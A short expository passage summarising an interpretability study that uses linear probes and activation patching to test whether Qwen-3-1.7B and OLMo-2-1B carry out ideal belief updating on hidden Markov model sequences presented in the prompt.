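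In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in ordinary language models. They gave Qwen-3-1.7B long sequences from hidden Markov models and no other training on them, so it had to infer the rules from the prompt. Linear probes could recover the ideal belief from its hidden states. They then patched in the states that different algorithms would have reached on another sequence, and checked whether the output changed to match. Overall, patching was most effective for an algorithm that learns from the prompt how to weight the last few observations. They conclude that these models approximate the best prediction from a limited window and don't carry out ideal belief updating. The two are hard to separate by patching because a good prediction from recent observations is usually close to the one the ideal belief implies.

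Probes could also read the belief from OLMo-2-1B's hidden states, but patching never made the output follow it, even when the researchers replaced the whole hidden state. The model predicted these sequences poorly, so it probably made little use of the belief. Both models predict statistically and have hidden states that contain the belief, but only Qwen's output followed the belief when it was patched.
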